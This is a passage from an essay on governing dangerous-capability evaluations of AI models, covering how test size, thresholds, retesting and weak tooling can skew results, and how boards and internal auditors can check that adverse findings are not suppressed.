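Stopping the test on day seven hurts the manager who asked for it, because the company must now use stronger safeguards or ask the board committee for consent. This depends on who has the burden of proof. If evaluators could call a model dangerous only when the whole interval lay above 50%, a short test would help the launch. A model that solved 58 of 100 tasks would have an interval of 48% to 68%, so evaluators couldn't call it dangerous. They could if it solved the full 300 tasks at the same rate, because the interval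 would narrow to 52% to 64%.

Cutting the time for each task is more dangerous than cutting the number of tasks, because it lowers the score without widening the interval much. The last row assumes that the model solves only 34% of the tasks when given an hour for each, and it then passes by a wider margin than in the full test. Testers do choose these time limits. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of AI office assistants, allowed a small model five to ten minutes per task and larger models fifteen, because they respond more slowly. The plan should therefore fix the hours per task as well as the number of days.

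A company that looked only at whether the score was below 50 out of 100 would clear a model whose true rate is exactly 50% about 46% of the time. The appeal to the score alone is still the most tempting, because 42 is less than 50.

Raising the threshold to 55% after seeing the score would be easy to notice. Switching to an 80% interval would be harder to notice, because the 50% limit would stay in place and the published range would look like the one from the full test. The confidence level therefore needs a date too. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of AI models used as graders, unusually discloses that one of its thresholds was set after the first results, and describes it as "a declared standard and not a pre-registered one."

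A company might also change the question and report that its tests found no difference between the new model and the last one. Small tests are bad at finding differences, especially when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model behaves unsafely 1% of the time, evaluators would need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. The eight sets of test prompts it examines would have between a 15% and a 59% chance. It is usually easier to show that one model's rate is below a limit than to detect a difference between two models.

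### Testing until the model passes

If a model's true rate is exactly 50%, it should not pass, but luck will let it through about 2.5% of the time. (The interval misses the true rate in 5% of tests, and in half of those it is too low.) Suppose that managers respond to each failure by asking for another test with fresh tasks. The chance that at least one of k independent tests passes wrongly is

1 − 0.975ᵏ,

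which is about 12% for five tests and more than half for 28. Every one of those tests could be perfectly honest. If the company published only the one that passed, readers would see a proper test with a proper interval.

Stopping early is a milder form of the same problem. If the team could stop at 100 tasks with a pass and otherwise continue to 300, a model at exactly 50% would have two chances to pass, and its risk of passing wrongly would rise to a little over 4%. The plan could allow for this by requiring a 97.5% interval at both points. In the invented release, the upper end of the final interval would then rise from 47.6% to 48.4%, and the model would still pass.

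Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to repeat a test, such as a crashed computer, and they can borrow rules for doing so from academic studies. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) allowed up to three attempts after a technical failure, applied the same fixed rule to every system, and logged each retry. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of AI agents that hand work to one another, rules out adding samples after seeing results. It starts with a pilot that checks only whether the equipment works, without estimating the effect under study. If the pilot fails, the researchers have to stop and register a new version of the plan. An evaluation team could check its mock network in the same way before anyone sees a score.

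Rerunning the same tasks adds less information than running new ones, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. *ClawsBench* measured a correlation of 0.48 between attempts at the same task. At that correlation, 100 tasks run three times give about as much information as 153 separate tasks, since 300 / (1 + 2 × 0.48) = 153. A team that treated them as 300 separate tasks would publish an interval that was too narrow.

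### When every run is wrong in the same direction

The interval accounts only for luck in which tasks the model got, not for evaluators failing to bring out what it can do. Suppose the model could solve 55% of the tasks with good hacking tools, but the team gave it poor ones and it solved 42%. With 300 tasks the interval is 36% to 48%. With 3,000 it narrows to 40% to 44%, so the team would be more confident of the wrong number. Repeating the test five times with the same poor tools would give similar scores, which would look like confirmation.

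Reading the failures would be more useful. The model failed 174 of the 300 tasks. If 39 of those failures came from a crashed tool or a refusal, and the model could otherwise have solved those tasks, its success rate would be 165 out of 300, or 55%.

A safety margin below the threshold doesn't necessarily help if the tests miss what the model can already do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes margins measured in computing power or in months, which allow only for a model that improves between tests.

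### What the records can show

A board member, auditor or regulator checking whether the firewall held has several kinds of evidence, and should start with the number of testing days because it is the hardest to dispute. The plan promised 20 days and 300 tasks. Computer logs show when the evaluators received the model and how long they ran it, so it would be obvious if they had used it for only seven days. The logs can't show whether 20 days was long enough, or whether the team spent half of them repairing a broken test network.

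Dated copies of the threshold, the formula and the time limits would expose the changes in the table, provided that someone outside management holds a copy from before the test. The auditor also needs to know when anyone first saw a score, because a threshold from March proves little if engineers had already tried the tasks on an early version of the model in February. The auditor can't tell from dates whether the company chose a lenient threshold in the first place.

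A log of managers' messages to evaluators, and of any overrides, can show who asked for what and how often, but it won't include conversations in a corridor. The auditor can compare the log with calendars and launch meetings, and should ask questions if it is empty during a tense launch week. The company must also keep the log long enough for auditors to use it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample audit finding in which a company had deleted incident records on its normal schedule before investigators could use them.

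An auditor could catch any softening of the wording by comparing the signed finding and its drafts with the published report. Some edits are proper, because a full description of an attack could help an attacker. The auditor should therefore ask for a reason for every sentence that became more reassuring. This comparison will miss an evaluator who expected pushback and wrote a mild first draft.

Exit interviews can uncover that kind of self-censorship. People who are leaving may talk about pressure that was never written down, especially if the interviewer works for the board. But some will have a grievance, and others will want a reference or a job at a rival, so the auditor should look for records that support what they say. Interviewing evaluators who moved to other teams also helps.

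### A rehearsal with a planted bad result

All of these checks examine past decisions, whereas a rehearsal lets the board watch the firewall in use. The board committee and the head auditor could take an older model that the company already knows to be over a threshold, disguise it as a new version and send it for evaluation. If the evaluators clear it, their tests are too weak or they have been too eager to please. Alternatively, the signers could agree to submit a false adverse finding. The auditor could then see whether it reached the committee on time with its wording unchanged, and whether any manager asked for another test.

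The committee would have to end the exercise before the false result reached customers or investors. Staff should know that rehearsals happen, but not when, because secret loyalty tests would damage the trust that evaluators and engineers need. Evaluators might still recognise the old model, and executives who suspected a drill would behave well. A successful rehearsal is therefore only mildly reassuring, although a failed one is strong evidence of a problem.

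### Why a record with no overrides proves little

A company may tell its board that executives have never overridden an evaluator. That may be because the executives respect the findings. It may also be because the evaluators never found anything unwelcome, because they softened their findings to avoid a fight, or because managers kept the tests too short to find much.

The small number of adverse findings adds to the problem. If evaluators made four a year and executives would override one in ten, there would still be about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that a given year would show no override.

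The board should ask how many findings were adverse or inconclusive and what happened after each one. Six findings of "not ruled out", all followed by stronger safeguards, would be much better evidence that the protections for evaluators work than a year with no adverse findings. Two overrides with written reasons might also be a good sign, because they would show that evaluators were willing to deliver bad news.

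### Three lines of checking

Somebody has to do all this checking regularly, and in most large companies that would be internal audit. In the three lines model, product teams are the first line and evaluators are the second. Internal auditors are the third line and check both.

In the invented release, the auditors would ask why the team chose 300 tasks, whether it got its 20 days, and whether the finding that reached the board was the one the evaluators had signed. They would not rerun the tasks. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that the head of risk tells the directors how large the risk is, while the head of audit tells them how far to trust that report. He suggests that auditors examine how the company decides which dangers to test for, and sit in on discussions of the results to challenge biased interpretations. They could also receive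 complaints from whistleblowers.

The model has well-known weaknesses. In his earlier article on the three lines, Schuett lists criticisms from other industries, including that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. The evaluators in the example might never learn that the engineers had built better hacking tools for their own use. Several layers of checking can also make the people in each layer careless, because they assume someone else will catch mistakes. The evidence in favour of the model is modest. One survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units did, but these perceptions may not reflect a real fall in risk.

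Gomez and colleagues work out how an AI company could set up such a team. Auditing how a company makes release decisions is the cheapest kind of audit they consider, because it relies mostly on interviews and documents, and its results stay valid longest, because the rules change slowly. But this kind of audit can miss what is happening technically. They cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and written procedures in 2017 but still failed to repair known flaws, which hackers then used. An auditor who reads the policies but can't see the test logs or speak to the evaluators can confirm only that good rules exist. Gomez and colleagues recommend that auditors in this position state that they are giving only "limited assurance".

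Timing is another difficulty. High-risk areas are normally audited once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three might come out between audits. Even the rapid reviews they describe take six to eight weeks, longer than the whole test in the example. It would be sensible to check the dates, days and wording at every major release, and leave the interviews and rehearsals for the annual audit.

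The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar structure. It calls for the outside auditor and the board committee to be independent, but Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) mentions no such requirement for the internal team that checks whether the controls work. A team that reported to the head of product could satisfy the wording and still be useless as a third line. Stan also points out that the outside auditors have no deadline.

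Companies' own descriptions are often no clearer. Microsoft's safety framework mentions "independent internal audit", and Stelling and colleagues gave the company 50% for this. They could not tell whether the auditors examine how well the safety controls work or only whether staff follow the procedure. In the invented release, auditors who checked only procedure would approve a test that followed its plan exactly, even if its hacking tools didn't work.

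### Keeping the auditors independent

Internal auditors are employees, so they can face the same pressures as evaluators. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, even when the auditors are formally independent. Managers may also press them to hurry. He adds that the benefits depend on individuals, and that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. A company that recruits auditors from its own safety team gets the technical knowledge, but those auditors may end up judging tests they helped to design. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period for this reason, and favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This would spread the knowledge more widely, although the specialists could also feel pressure because they would want to be hired again.

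Audits also cause delay. Schuett thinks an internal audit might have held up GPT-4 for weeks or months. He argues that the delay could have been in the company's interest, and notes that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example only partly supports him, because investors could see Bard's mistakes immediately but may never see a dangerous capability that a rushed test missed.

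Directors can look for signs that management has captured the auditors. One would be an audit plan that covers expenses and office security every year but never a release decision. Another would be a series of reports that management accepts without argument. The committee should ask the head of audit, with no executives in the room, what the team wanted to examine but could not.
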